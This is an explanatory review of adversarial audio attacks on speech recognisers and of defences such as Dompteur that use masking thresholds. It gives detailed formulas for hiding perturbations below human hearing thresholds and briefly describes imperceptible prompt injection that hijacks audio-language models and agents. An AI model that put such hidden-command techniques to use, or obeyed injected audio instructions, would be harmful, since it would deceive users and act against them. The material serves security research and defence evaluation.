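# Adaptive adversarial attacks on perception-based audio defences

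## Adversarial audio, hearing and defences based on hearing

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. In audio, the input is a recording and the system is usually a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text for voice assistants, dictation and captions. The attacker adds a faint sound, called the perturbation, to an ordinary recording, called the carrier. The recogniser then outputs a sentence nobody spoke, while a person listening to the same file hears the carrier and perhaps a little hiss.

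An attack on a speech recogniser can be inaudible because recognisers react to parts of a signal that people can't hear. Perception-based defences use knowledge of human hearing to remove those parts, or to build recognisers that ignore them. Any attack that still works should then have to use sound that people can hear.

Attacks now also target audio-language models, which are chatbots that take in sound directly and can sometimes act on it by searching the web or sending email. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in recordings and made 13 such models misbehave, with average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour.

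### From waveform to words

Digital sound is a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second for speech, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Most recognisers first convert this list into a short-time spectrum, which shows the frequencies present from moment to moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper. Whisper cuts the sound into windows 25 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window it computes the logarithm of the energy in 80 frequency bands, so one second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network called the encoder turns the columns into an internal representation, and a decoder produces the text from it piece by piece, using the text so far to predict what comes next.

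Kaldi, an older open-source toolkit, instead uses a neural network to estimate how probable each speech sound is in each short frame. A separate search then combines those estimates with a model of likely word sequences to pick the best sentence. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) used Kaldi for both its defence and its attack, so its results concern a design that has since fallen behind. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems as of 27 March 2026, and its breakdown of the open models by architecture includes no hybrids like Kaldi's. The best system got 5.42% of words wrong on average on short English clips, and Whisper Large v3 got 7.44% wrong.

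### Finding a perturbation

Write $x$ for the carrier, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x' = x + \delta$ for the altered recording. A targeted attack needs a $\delta$ for which the recogniser outputs the attacker's phrase $y'$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(x') = y'$$

An untargeted attack only needs the recogniser to get the words wrong.

Attackers find $\delta$ with the same mathematics that engineers use to train neural networks, except that they adjust the recording instead of the network's internal parameters. In the attack that Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, the attacker runs the current recording through the system and computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. The attacker then applies the chain rule backwards through the network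 to get the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each input value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker nudges each value in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Each step of Kaldi's spectrum computation also has a derivative, so Schönherr and colleagues could carry the gradient back to the raw samples. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples to adjust, which is why many tiny changes can add up to a different transcribed sentence.

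Left alone, this loop has no reason to keep the perturbation quiet. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, therefore minimised the size of the perturbation and the loss together:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{with the loudness of } \delta \text{ at most } \tau$$

Here $t$ is the target phrase, $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ is the weight on the loss. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the cap $\tau$ and searched again, until they found no solution. They attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, with 100 recordings and ten wrong phrases for each, and every attempt succeeded. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card. They fed the files straight into the software, so they did not test whether the attack works when the sound is played through a loudspeaker into a room.

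### Decibels and word errors

A decibel (dB) figure expresses a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For energies it is ten times the base-10 logarithm of one energy divided by the other. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) applies this to the carrier and the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

At 20 dB the perturbation has one hundredth of the carrier's energy, and at 0 dB the two have equal energy. At negative values the perturbation has more energy than the carrier, and at −10 dB it has ten times as much.

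A single ratio for a whole file can hide a lot, since speech is full of pauses and noise stands out in a pause. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg) computes the ratio for each short segment and then averages the decibel values:

$$\mathrm{SNRseg} = \frac{1}{K}\left(10 \log_{10}\frac{C_1}{P_1} + 10 \log_{10}\frac{C_2}{P_2} + \dots + 10 \log_{10}\frac{C_K}{P_K}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of segments. $C_1$ is the carrier's energy in the first segment, which is the sum of its squared samples there, and $P_1$ is the perturbation's energy in the same segment. Eisenhofer and colleagues used segments of 256 samples, or 16 milliseconds. If a recording has two segments, one loud with energy 1,000 and one quiet with energy 1, and noise of energy 1 is added to each, the segments have SNRs of 30 dB and 0 dB, so SNRseg is 15 dB. The SNR of the whole file is 27 dB, because the loud segment contains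 nearly all of the carrier's energy.

Carlini and Wagner used another decibel figure, which readers can easily mistake for an SNR. They measured the perturbation's highest peak relative to the carrier's, so quieter attacks get more negative numbers. Their average of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the carrier's, whereas an SNR of −31 dB would mean noise far louder than the carrier. Converting one figure into the other requires the recordings, because a brief click and a steady hum can have the same peak and very different energies.

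Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hearing the Unspoken* that limits on the size of individual samples, a practice borrowed from image research, match audibility poorly, and they use SNR instead. SNR is an improvement, but part of their criticism also applies to it, because it ignores frequency and the carrier can mask even a large perturbation at the right frequencies. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat SNRseg as an approximation and also ran a listening test.

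The other standard measure concerns the text. Word error rate (WER) counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words ($S$, $D$ and $I$) that separate the output from a reference text of $N$ words:

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn on the light", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, so the WER is 40%. If someone says only "stop" and the recogniser outputs "please stop talking now", the three insertions give a WER of 300%.

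How to read a WER depends on the reference text, which is the attacker's phrase for a targeted attack, where 0% means complete success, and what the speaker said for an untargeted attack or a measure of ordinary accuracy. In the untargeted attack by Xie and colleagues, the attacker listens to the start of an utterance, has a language model guess the coming words, and plays interference over the next three seconds. At 20 dB SNR, the attack raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6%. WER does not account for meaning, so "off" for "on" counts as one error, the same as a harmless slip. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and format before counting errors cut the WER by up to half on some speech datasets.

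### What the ear misses

The threshold of hearing in quiet is the level below which an average listener cannot hear a sound of a given frequency, even in a silent room. It is lowest at roughly 2 to 5 kilohertz and rises towards both ends of the audible range, so very low and very high sounds need far more energy before a listener hears them.

Other sounds raise the threshold, an effect called masking. Researchers measure it by finding the quietest level at which a listener detects a target sound, first alone and then with a masking sound, and taking the difference in decibels (Necciari, Laback and colleagues, 2016, *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli*). If someone can just hear a beep at 10 dB in a quiet room but needs 30 dB once a fan is running, the fan produces 20 dB of masking.

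In frequency masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies while it lasts. For example, a strong tone at 1 kilohertz can hide a weak one at 1.1 kilohertz. In temporal masking, a loud sound can hide quieter ones that come shortly before or after it. The auditory system takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, according to Eisenhofer and colleagues, and quiet sounds in that interval go unheard. The effect on earlier sounds is much weaker, and its cause is uncertain. *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing experiments, suggests that it comes from attention or from listeners confusing the two sounds.

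Together, these effects give a masking threshold for each moment and frequency of a recording, the level below which added sound should be inaudible. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder estimates these thresholds and uses little data for sound below them. Schönherr and colleagues used MP3's thresholds to decide where an attacker may add sound. Three years later, Eisenhofer and colleagues, including some of the same people, used thresholds from the same family of standards to delete the sound below them.

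These thresholds are rough predictions of what an average listener can hear. Necciari and colleagues note that most masking models are based on experiments with long sounds or sounds that cover many frequencies, and that simply adding the effects of masking in time and in frequency gives results that clearly disagree with measurements. When a sound is described as "below the masking threshold", a model predicts that people won't hear it, which is weaker evidence than listeners reporting that they can't.

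### Why defenders aim for audible attacks

An attacker needs to conceal an attack only when someone else might notice it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the attack they study from a jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to break its safety rules and has little reason to hide it. In their attack, a third party tampers with a recording that an unsuspecting user then plays to the model, and the attack fails if the user notices something odd. Making attacks audible therefore helps against third parties but does almost nothing against jailbreakers. It also helps little when nobody is listening, as with the software agents Chen and colleagues mention, which fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own.

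Defenders settle for making attacks audible instead of stopping them all because, as Eisenhofer and colleagues explain, an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can attack any recogniser that works. Suppose the carrier is birdsong and the attacker wants the system to open a garage. An attacker with full control of the input can replace the birdsong with a recording of somebody saying "open the garage", which in the notation above is just a very large $\delta$. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly, as it should, and a defence that blocked the recording would block the owner too.

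Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore set no limit on the perturbation. They accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make every successful one clearly audible to people. A bystander who hears a strange voice, or a burst of noise over the birdsong, has a chance to step in. By this standard, an attack's success rate matters less than how quiet a successful attack can be, and a defence can achieve its aim even if every attack succeeds, as long as people can clearly hear them.

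### Audible, noticed, understood

Saying that a person perceives a perturbation can mean several things. The perturbation is audible if a listener can detect it by comparison, for instance by playing the altered and original files one after the other. It is noticed if a listener remarks on it without prompting. It is understood if the listener makes out the hidden command.

People miss sounds that are well above threshold when they are busy. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, had participants search a visual display while listening for a tone. Participants were worse at detecting the tone when the search was harder, even though they knew to expect it on half the trials. A review of distraction research, *The dual system model of distraction*, describes an experiment in which non-musicians counted drum beats in a piece of music while an electric guitar solo played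 over the last 20 seconds. Only one of them noticed the guitar, whereas more than half of the non-musicians who weren't counting mentioned it. A user busy with something else might likewise miss a perturbation as loud as a guitar solo, even though it would be audible by any test.

Hearing researchers measure the level at which people detect speech in noise separately from the level at which they recognise the words. *Similar EEG Activity Patterns During Experimentally-Induced Auditory Illusions and Veridical Perceptions*, for example, required only detection.

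Papers on attacks sometimes blur these differences. Schönherr and colleagues state in their summary that none of their hidden phrases were audible to listeners. In the test behind this claim, people were asked to transcribe what they heard, and they wrote down the original speech. That is good evidence that nobody understood the hidden command, but it doesn't show whether they heard noise. The same team examined that separately by asking listeners to rate sound quality. Whether people notice the noise matters most for a defence of the kind Eisenhofer and colleagues propose, and a user at home has no clean original to compare with.

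### Attackers who know the defence

An attack designed for an undefended recogniser is a poor test of a defended one. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their filter against an existing attack that hides its changes under the masking threshold. The attack never succeeded, because the filter removes the parts of the signal where those changes are hidden. They did succeed with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the filter and includes it in the optimisation so that the gradient accounts for what the filter will remove.

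Researchers usually assume that the adaptive attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The assumption also has a practical basis, because attackers can build an approximate copy of a secret system, attack the copy with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the original.

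Even then, a failed attack may not show that a defence is robust, because the attacker needs a usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every sample to coarse steps. A tiny change in the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. The system looks robust, although many perturbations may still fool it. This problem is called gradient masking, and an attacker can often get round it by using a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient. Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with some audio-language models that convert sound into discrete tokens, a step that blocks the gradient even though it wasn't intended as a defence. Their attack succeeded when they replaced the discrete choice of tokens with a differentiable form of sampling.

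A white-box attack can also be weak. Xie and colleagues compared their live attack, which uses only the start of an utterance, with projected gradient descent, a standard method that had the complete recording and the correct transcript. With no processing delay, the live attack did more damage. They take this as a sign that the language model's guesses are valuable. But an attacker with the whole recording also has its beginning and could have computed the same perturbation, so the informed attack must have stopped well short of the best one available. A defence tested only against that attack would have looked safer than it was.

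## How attackers hide a change under louder sound

To hide a perturbation, an attacker first estimates the masking threshold, which is how much added sound the carrier should cover at each moment and frequency. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that stays under this threshold and still fools the system. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains in full how to compute the threshold, and several later attacks use the same method or a similar one.

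### Computing the threshold

Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and use a Fourier transform to split each window into frequency bins about 8 Hz wide. Write $s_x(k)$ for the transform's value in bin $k$ and $N$ for the window length. The power in each bin, in decibels, is

$$p_x(k) = 10 \log_{10}\left|\frac{s_x(k)}{N}\right|^2$$

These decibels describe numbers in a file, while hearing thresholds describe sound that reaches an ear. Nobody can tell from the file how loud the user will play it, so Qin and colleagues assume a volume. They shift all the levels so that the loudest is 96 dB:

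$$\bar p_x(k) = 96 - \max_k p_x(k) + p_x(k)$$

They shift the perturbation's levels by the same amount, so that the two remain comparable.

The next step converts frequency to the Bark scale, which divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that follow the ear's own ability to separate sounds. One Bark is about 160 Hz wide at 1 kHz and nearly 900 Hz wide at 5 kHz. Masking spreads over a similar number of Barks wherever the louder sound lies, so one rule can serve for the whole range. For a frequency $f$ in hertz,

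$$b(f) = 13 \arctan\left(\frac{0.76 f}{1000}\right) + 3.5 \arctan\left(\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right)$$

with the arctangents in radians. A frequency of 1 kHz comes out at 8.51 Bark.

Only peaks in the spectrum count as maskers, the sounds that hide others. A peak must lie above the threshold of hearing in quiet and be the highest point within half a Bark. Take a masker with level $L$ at position $b_m$. The threshold that it produces at position $b$ is

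$$T(b) = L - 6.025 - 0.275\, b_m + S(b)$$

$$S(b) = \begin{cases} 27\,(b - b_m) & \text{if } b \le b_m \\ \left(-27 + 0.37 \max(L-40,\,0)\right)(b - b_m) & \text{if } b > b_m \end{cases}$$

Below the masker's frequency, $b - b_m$ is negative, so the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the threshold falls more gently, and the slope gets gentler as the masker gets louder. A sound therefore hides higher sounds better than lower ones.

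The last step adds the threshold in quiet. With $F$ for the frequency in kilohertz, Qin and colleagues approximate it as

$$A = 3.64\,F^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6\,(F - 3.3)^2} + 0.001\,F^4$$

This gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz . If $T_j$ is the threshold from masker $j$, the overall threshold is

$$\theta_x = 10 \log_{10}\left(10^{A/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\right)$$

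The formula adds powers, although Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive "in the logarithmic domain". If two maskers each give a threshold of 50 dB at some frequency, their combined threshold there is 53 dB. Adding the decibel values would give 100 dB.

### A worked example

Suppose the carrier contains a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz. At the tone's own frequency, the masking threshold is 70 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51, or 61.6 dB. Above the tone, the slope is −27 + 0.37 × 30, or −15.9 dB per Bark, so the threshold one Bark above the tone is 45.7 dB. One Bark below the tone, it is 61.6 − 27, or 34.6 dB. The threshold in quiet is so much lower here that adding it changes these results by less than 0.01 dB.

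| Position | Frequency | Threshold under a 70 dB tone | Threshold under a 90 dB tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bark below | about 850 Hz | 34.6 dB | 54.6 dB |
| At the tone | 1,000 Hz | 61.6 dB | 81.6 dB |
| One Bark above | about 1,170 Hz | 45.7 dB | 73.1 dB |

Making the tone 20 dB louder raises the threshold by 20 dB at and below its frequency, but by more than 27 dB one Bark above it.

Anyone who copies these formulas from a later paper should check them against the original. Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, leave out the square in the Bark formula, which moves 1 kHz to 8.91 Bark. They also measure distance from the masker in the opposite direction without correctly adjusting the rest of the formula. Their code may be correct, but as printed, the threshold rises with distance from the masker, so a 70 dB tone would hide a sound of more than 88 dB one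 Bark below it.

### Steering the gradient

Schönherr and colleagues built the first attack of this kind in 2018, with thresholds from MP3 encoding. They used the thresholds to control where each step of the optimisation could change the recording. Write $H$ for the threshold at time $t$ and frequency $k$, and $D$ for the level of the change made so far. The remaining room is

$$\Phi^*(t,k) = \max\left(H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda,\; 0\right)$$

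The tolerance $\lambda$, in decibels, sets how far the perturbation may exceed the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues took the room left below this limit, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the gradient by the result. The attack could then make large changes where the carrier left plenty of room and no changes where none remained. Another factor, computed from the thresholds alone, reduced changes where the thresholds were low.

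The timing of the hidden phrase also mattered. Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, can recognise the same phrase at many speeds, so they used a standard algorithm called forced alignment to find the timing that best suited the carrier. At a tolerance of 20 dB, this cut the WER against the attacker's phrase from 64% to 36% and reduced the noise.

Strict thresholds made the attack much harder. With speech as the carrier and 500 optimisation steps, the word error rate was about 2% without thresholds and 138% with zero tolerance. Longer searches helped. With up to 5,000 steps on random pairs of carrier and phrase, at most nine of 100 attempts failed, even with zero tolerance.

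However, zero tolerance did not keep the perturbation below the threshold. Multiplying the gradient by zero stops further changes at that point but doesn't undo earlier ones, and changes at one frequency also affect neighbouring frequencies. The team's noise measure, which averages the excess over the threshold, was still about 3 dB for speech at this setting, compared with 10 dB without thresholds. (The printed formula has a sign error. It makes positive values mean room left below the threshold, but the results only make sense if positive values mean excess.) Listeners also usually rated the altered files below the originals.

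### Penalising what rises above the threshold

Qin and colleagues instead added a penalty to the quantity that the attacker minimises. With $\bar p_\delta(k)$ for the perturbation's level in bin $k$, the penalty for one window is

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor} \max\left(\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right)$$

This is a hinge loss, which is zero up to the threshold and grows in proportion to the excess above it. If a perturbation is 5 dB below the threshold in one bin, level with it in another and 6 dB above it in a third, the three bins contribute 0, 0 and 6. Making a hidden component quieter does not lower the penalty, so the optimisation can raise each component as far as the carrier will mask it. Unlike the gate of Schönherr and colleagues, the penalty also reduces components that have already grown too loud.

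The full objective is the recogniser's loss for the target phrase plus $\alpha\,\ell_\theta$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both parts from the start, because fooling the network while pushing a large perturbation under the threshold asks too much at once. They therefore split the attack into two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps, they ignored masking and looked for any small perturbation that worked, using Carlini and Wagner's shrinking cap on its size.
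2. For another 4,000 steps, they removed the cap and switched on the penalty with a small weight. Every 20 steps they raised the weight by 20% if the attack still worked, and every 50 steps they lowered it by 20% if the attack had failed.

The perturbation can gain energy in the second stage, as long as the new energy lies where the carrier covers it.

The logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them from the penalty and compared powers instead of decibels. An excess of 10 dB over a 60 dB threshold then adds a thousand times as much to the penalty as the same excess over a 30 dB threshold. The penalty is therefore weakest in the quiet parts of a recording, where there is the least other sound to hide the change.

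Researchers altered 1,000 recordings to make Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google, transcribe each one as a different full sentence, and every attack succeeded. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without a mistake, so it produced the attackers' sentences more reliably than it transcribed real speech. Listeners who compared the files in pairs could still pick out the original more often than chance.

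When Qin and colleagues simulated playing the files in a room, none of these attacks worked. They raised the success rate to about 50% by optimising the attacks over many random simulated rooms, but the changes then became much easier to hear.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used a similar penalty and tested the result with a loudspeaker and a laptop microphone. None of ten playbacks produced the exact target phrase without the penalty, while four of ten did with a modest one, though the perturbation still sounded like noise. Protopopov credits the penalty with making the attack more robust, but generating that attack took 11.5 hours instead of one, and the longer optimisation could explain the improvement by itself. He did not increase the penalty further because stronger penalties took exponentially more steps.

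*E2E-VGuard* (2025) also uses the hinge loss, but to hide changes that protect a person's voice from cloning. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, use it to attack the components that turn speech into tokens for language models, and they aim only for noise that listeners would find acceptable. Their results suggest that a perturbation's energy is a poor predictor of the damage it can do. Their perturbation raised the WER of a system using HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, to 193%, while random noise of the same energy gave about 10%.

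### Attacks on systems that clean up speech

Video-call software uses neural networks to remove background noise from speech, and hearing aids may do so in future. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* that noise added by an attacker can make such a network turn clear speech into gibberish.

The attack changes the usual masking threshold in two ways. It adds temporal masking, in which a loud sound covers quieter ones for up to 100 milliseconds afterwards and 20 milliseconds beforehand, so the attacker can make louder changes. It also lowers every threshold by 12 dB, to about one-sixteenth of the power, because people had still detected earlier masked attacks. After each optimisation step, it enforces the limit by shrinking any component that exceeds it.

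The attacks made three of the four denoisers reliably produce unintelligible speech, even when the input had almost no background noise to hide the change. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, often failed too but was more resistant. Its gradients grew so large that they disrupted the attack's optimisation. This is a form of gradient masking, so the resistance is weak evidence of real robustness.

Schwarzer and colleagues then tested the three weaker denoisers with 15 audio and multimedia researchers, using thresholds lowered by 16 dB. The participants could understand the altered speech before the denoiser processed it, but almost none of the words afterwards. In a separate ABX test, they heard an original and an altered recording and had to say which one a third clip matched. They were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The team's statistical test found no significant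 difference from guessing, but each person judged only 12 pairs, results varied widely between people and recordings, and the team concedes that a less cautious test might have found a difference. The changes were hard to hear, but some listeners may well have heard some of them.

Lowering the thresholds seems to have made the added noise less noticeable. Schwarzer and colleagues compared several limits on one sample. The original threshold of Qin and colleagues allowed the strongest attack but left the most noticeable noise. With the thresholds lowered by 8 dB, they could still hear crackling, which disappeared at stricter settings.

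Making a denoiser output a chosen sentence proved harder. The attack maximised STOI, a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is by comparing it with a clean reference, here the target sentence. The attack often succeeded by this score, but when the researchers listened, they heard at most a faint robotic hint of the target, even in outputs that scored above 0.5. Once the attack had optimised for STOI, a high score no longer meant that people could understand the speech, although a low score was a reliable sign that they couldn't.

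In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) reported more success with targeted attacks on similar systems. They reused the gradient gate from 2018, capped the perturbation's total energy, and tried tolerances of 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB on 100 pairs of noisy recordings and target sentences. They measured success by transcribing the output with Whisper and comparing the text with the target. The table compares their results for a system that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech with those of the 2018 attack on Kaldi.

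| Tolerance above the threshold | WER against the target, Schönherr and colleagues | WER against the target, Makarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2% | 15% |
| 40 dB | 11% | 20% |
| 20 dB | 36% | 20% |
| 10 dB | 93% | 49% |
| 0 dB | 138% | 137% |

In both cases the attack worked well only when it could exceed the threshold by a wide margin. A tolerance of 20 dB allows 100 times the threshold's power, and 40 dB allows 10,000 times. In the worked example, 20 dB would allow added sound at about 82 dB on top of a 70 dB tone. The attack does not have to use all of this, and with the 20 dB tolerance the perturbation had about one-twentieth of the carrier's energy. Even so, a perturbation allowed to exceed the threshold by this much is not hidden by the masking model's definition.

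The attack may have failed at zero tolerance partly because the search was short. Makarov and colleagues ran 150 steps, while Schwarzer and colleagues ran 5,000 to 20,000. Schwarzer and colleagues' main attack also had an easier goal, since there are far more ways to ruin a sentence than to replace it with another.

The attack did not optimise for Whisper's transcripts, so they are better evidence of a successful targeted attack than the STOI scores. But Makarov and colleagues ran no listening test, so it is unknown whether people would hear the target sentence in the output or the perturbation in the input.

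They also attacked a diffusion model, which produces clean speech by removing noise over many partly random steps. With a 20 dB tolerance and the same energy cap, the WER against the target was 80%, compared with 20% for the direct system. Some of this resistance comes from the randomness. When the perturbation had no limit, fixing the random choices in advance lowered the WER from 47% to 27%.

### Where the model of hearing is only approximate

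Some researchers rely on the masking threshold alone as evidence that people won't hear an attack. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, attacked a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. They kept every component of the perturbation at or below the threshold and forced the assistant to give a chosen response in 91.7% of trials. They call the attack imperceptible but report no listening test of it. Their claim therefore depends on how well the threshold formulas predict what a particular person hears in a particular room.

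Playback volume is one source of error. Qin and colleagues assume that the loudest component reaches the ear at 96 dB, which is far louder than conversation. If this component is a 1 kHz tone, the formulas predict that it hides sounds of up to 81 dB one Bark above it. If the user plays the file 30 dB more quietly, a sound at that limit drops to 51 dB. But masking spreads less from quieter sounds, so the masking threshold there drops further, to 40 dB. The sound is now 11 dB above the threshold, unless another part of the carrier masks it. Turning the volume down can also help the attacker by pushing faint components below the threshold in quiet.

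People with sharper hearing can detect sounds below the average threshold in quiet. Practice also matters, since participants in Qin and colleagues' study became slightly better at spotting altered files as they went along.

Treating each frequency bin separately can underestimate how audible a perturbation is. The ear pools sound over a band roughly one Bark wide, which at 1 kHz contains about 20 of Qin and colleagues' bins. A perturbation that just meets the limit in all 20 bins can have up to 13 dB more energy in the band than in any single bin. This may partly explain why Schwarzer and colleagues had to lower the thresholds by a similar amount.

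Long windows cause a related problem with timing. If a loud syllable begins halfway through a 128-millisecond window, it raises the threshold for the whole window, including the quiet half before the syllable. The perturbation can then play for some 60 milliseconds before the syllable starts, but in the model that Schwarzer and colleagues used, a sound masks only about the 20 milliseconds before it.

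Other simplifications make the threshold too strict. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, although noise-like sounds, such as the hiss of an "s", hide more than tones do. They also leave out temporal masking, which allowed about 3.6 dB more perturbation in Schwarzer and colleagues' one-sample comparison. Because some errors make the threshold too strict and others make it too lenient, and they vary with the recording, no single correction can guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible.

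## Removing inaudible sound, and attacking a recogniser that does so

An attacker can hide added sound below the masking threshold, and a defender can respond by deleting everything below it. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a recogniser called Dompteur on this idea in 2021. They then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and released the code and trained models.

The headline result is that Dompteur made successful attacks 24.33 dB noisier. That figure is based on two successful attacks, and the attack had weaknesses that may have added unnecessary noise.

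### What the filter deletes

Dompteur first computes a short-time spectrum, which divides the recording into cells. Each cell covers one short window of time, $n$, and one narrow range of frequencies, $k$. The filter compares the sound level in the cell, $S(n,k)$, with the hearing threshold there, $H(n,k)$, and sets a mask:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

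It then multiplies each cell by its mask value to get the filtered spectrum, $T(n,k) = S(n,k)\,M(n,k)$. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones, so each cell either passes unchanged or becomes silent. "Mask" here does not refer to masking in the ear. The thresholds come from MPEG-1, the standard that also defines MP3.

The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, controls how much the filter deletes. At zero, the filter deletes only sounds that the hearing model predicts people can't hear. At 12 dB, it also deletes audible sounds with up to about 16 times the threshold's power. The extra deletion gives the defender some protection against errors in the thresholds, just as Schwarzer and colleagues' 12 dB margin protected the attacker.

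In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz produces a threshold of 45.7 dB one Bark above it. With $\Phi$ at zero, the filter would delete a 40 dB sound at that position but keep a 50 dB one. With $\Phi$ at 6 dB, it would delete both. Anyone who builds a similar filter with different thresholds would have to choose $\Phi$ afresh, because a large margin that works with one hearing model can fail with another. Under the formulas of Qin and colleagues, the threshold at the tone's own frequency is only 8.4 dB below the tone, so a 12 dB margin would delete the tone itself. Dompteur still recognises speech at 12 dB, so its thresholds must lie further below the loud parts of the signal.

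A band-pass filter also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Recordings with 16,000 samples per second contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, and Eisenhofer and colleagues put the range of the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. They chose a band wider than the voice range because it gave the fewest errors among the 36 combinations of limits they tried.

### Why they retrained the recogniser

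Earlier defences put a filter, or a step such as MP3 compression, in front of an existing recogniser. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech, using about 81 hours of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They wanted the network to learn only from sounds that people can hear, because a network trained on unfiltered recordings may depend on sounds that the filter removes.

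To test this, they gave filtered and unfiltered speech to the original recogniser and to two retrained ones, with $\Phi$ set to zero. When they gave Dompteur unfiltered speech, they switched its masking filter off.

| Recogniser | WER on unfiltered speech | WER on filtered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Dompteur without band limits | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Dompteur with band limits | 6.33% | 6.10% |

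Filtering raised the unmodified recogniser's errors by almost half. It removes information, and it also leaves abrupt silent holes in the spectrum that are absent from the ordinary speech the network was trained on. Retraining can adapt the network to the holes but can't restore the deleted information. After retraining, filtering added only about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 2.84 before. Most of the original increase therefore probably came from the unfamiliar holes, and the results support a weaker claim than Eisenhofer and colleagues' conclusion that Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible sound.

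Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost to the filter, which makes the filter practical. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that it also improves security, because it confines the attacker to audible sound instead of merely destroying existing perturbations. But the filter alone decides which cells reach the network, so a network that hadn't been retrained would receive the same ones. Retraining may still make the network harder to fool. They did not run their adaptive attack on a filtered recogniser without retraining it, so we can't tell from their results how much of the security comes from retraining and how much from the filter.

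Stricter filtering raised the WER. With the band limits in place, the WER was 5.55% without the masking filter, 6.10% at $\Phi = 0$, 7.37% at 12 dB and 7.83% at 14 dB. At the strictest setting, Dompteur made about a third more errors than unmodified Kaldi.

These figures come from 333 test sentences, or 42 minutes of speech. For each setting, Eisenhofer and colleagues trained three models and reported the one with the fewest errors on those same sentences. The band limits appeared to reduce the error rate from 5.90% to 5.55%, a difference of roughly 20 words in the whole test. Picking the best of many models could produce a gain of that size by luck. The loss at 14 dB is about five times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

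### An attack that accounts for the filter

The adaptive attack extends the 2018 attack by Schönherr and colleagues, which in its original form never succeeded against Dompteur. The original attack sets in advance which speech sound the network should output at each moment, then adjusts the recording to produce those outputs.

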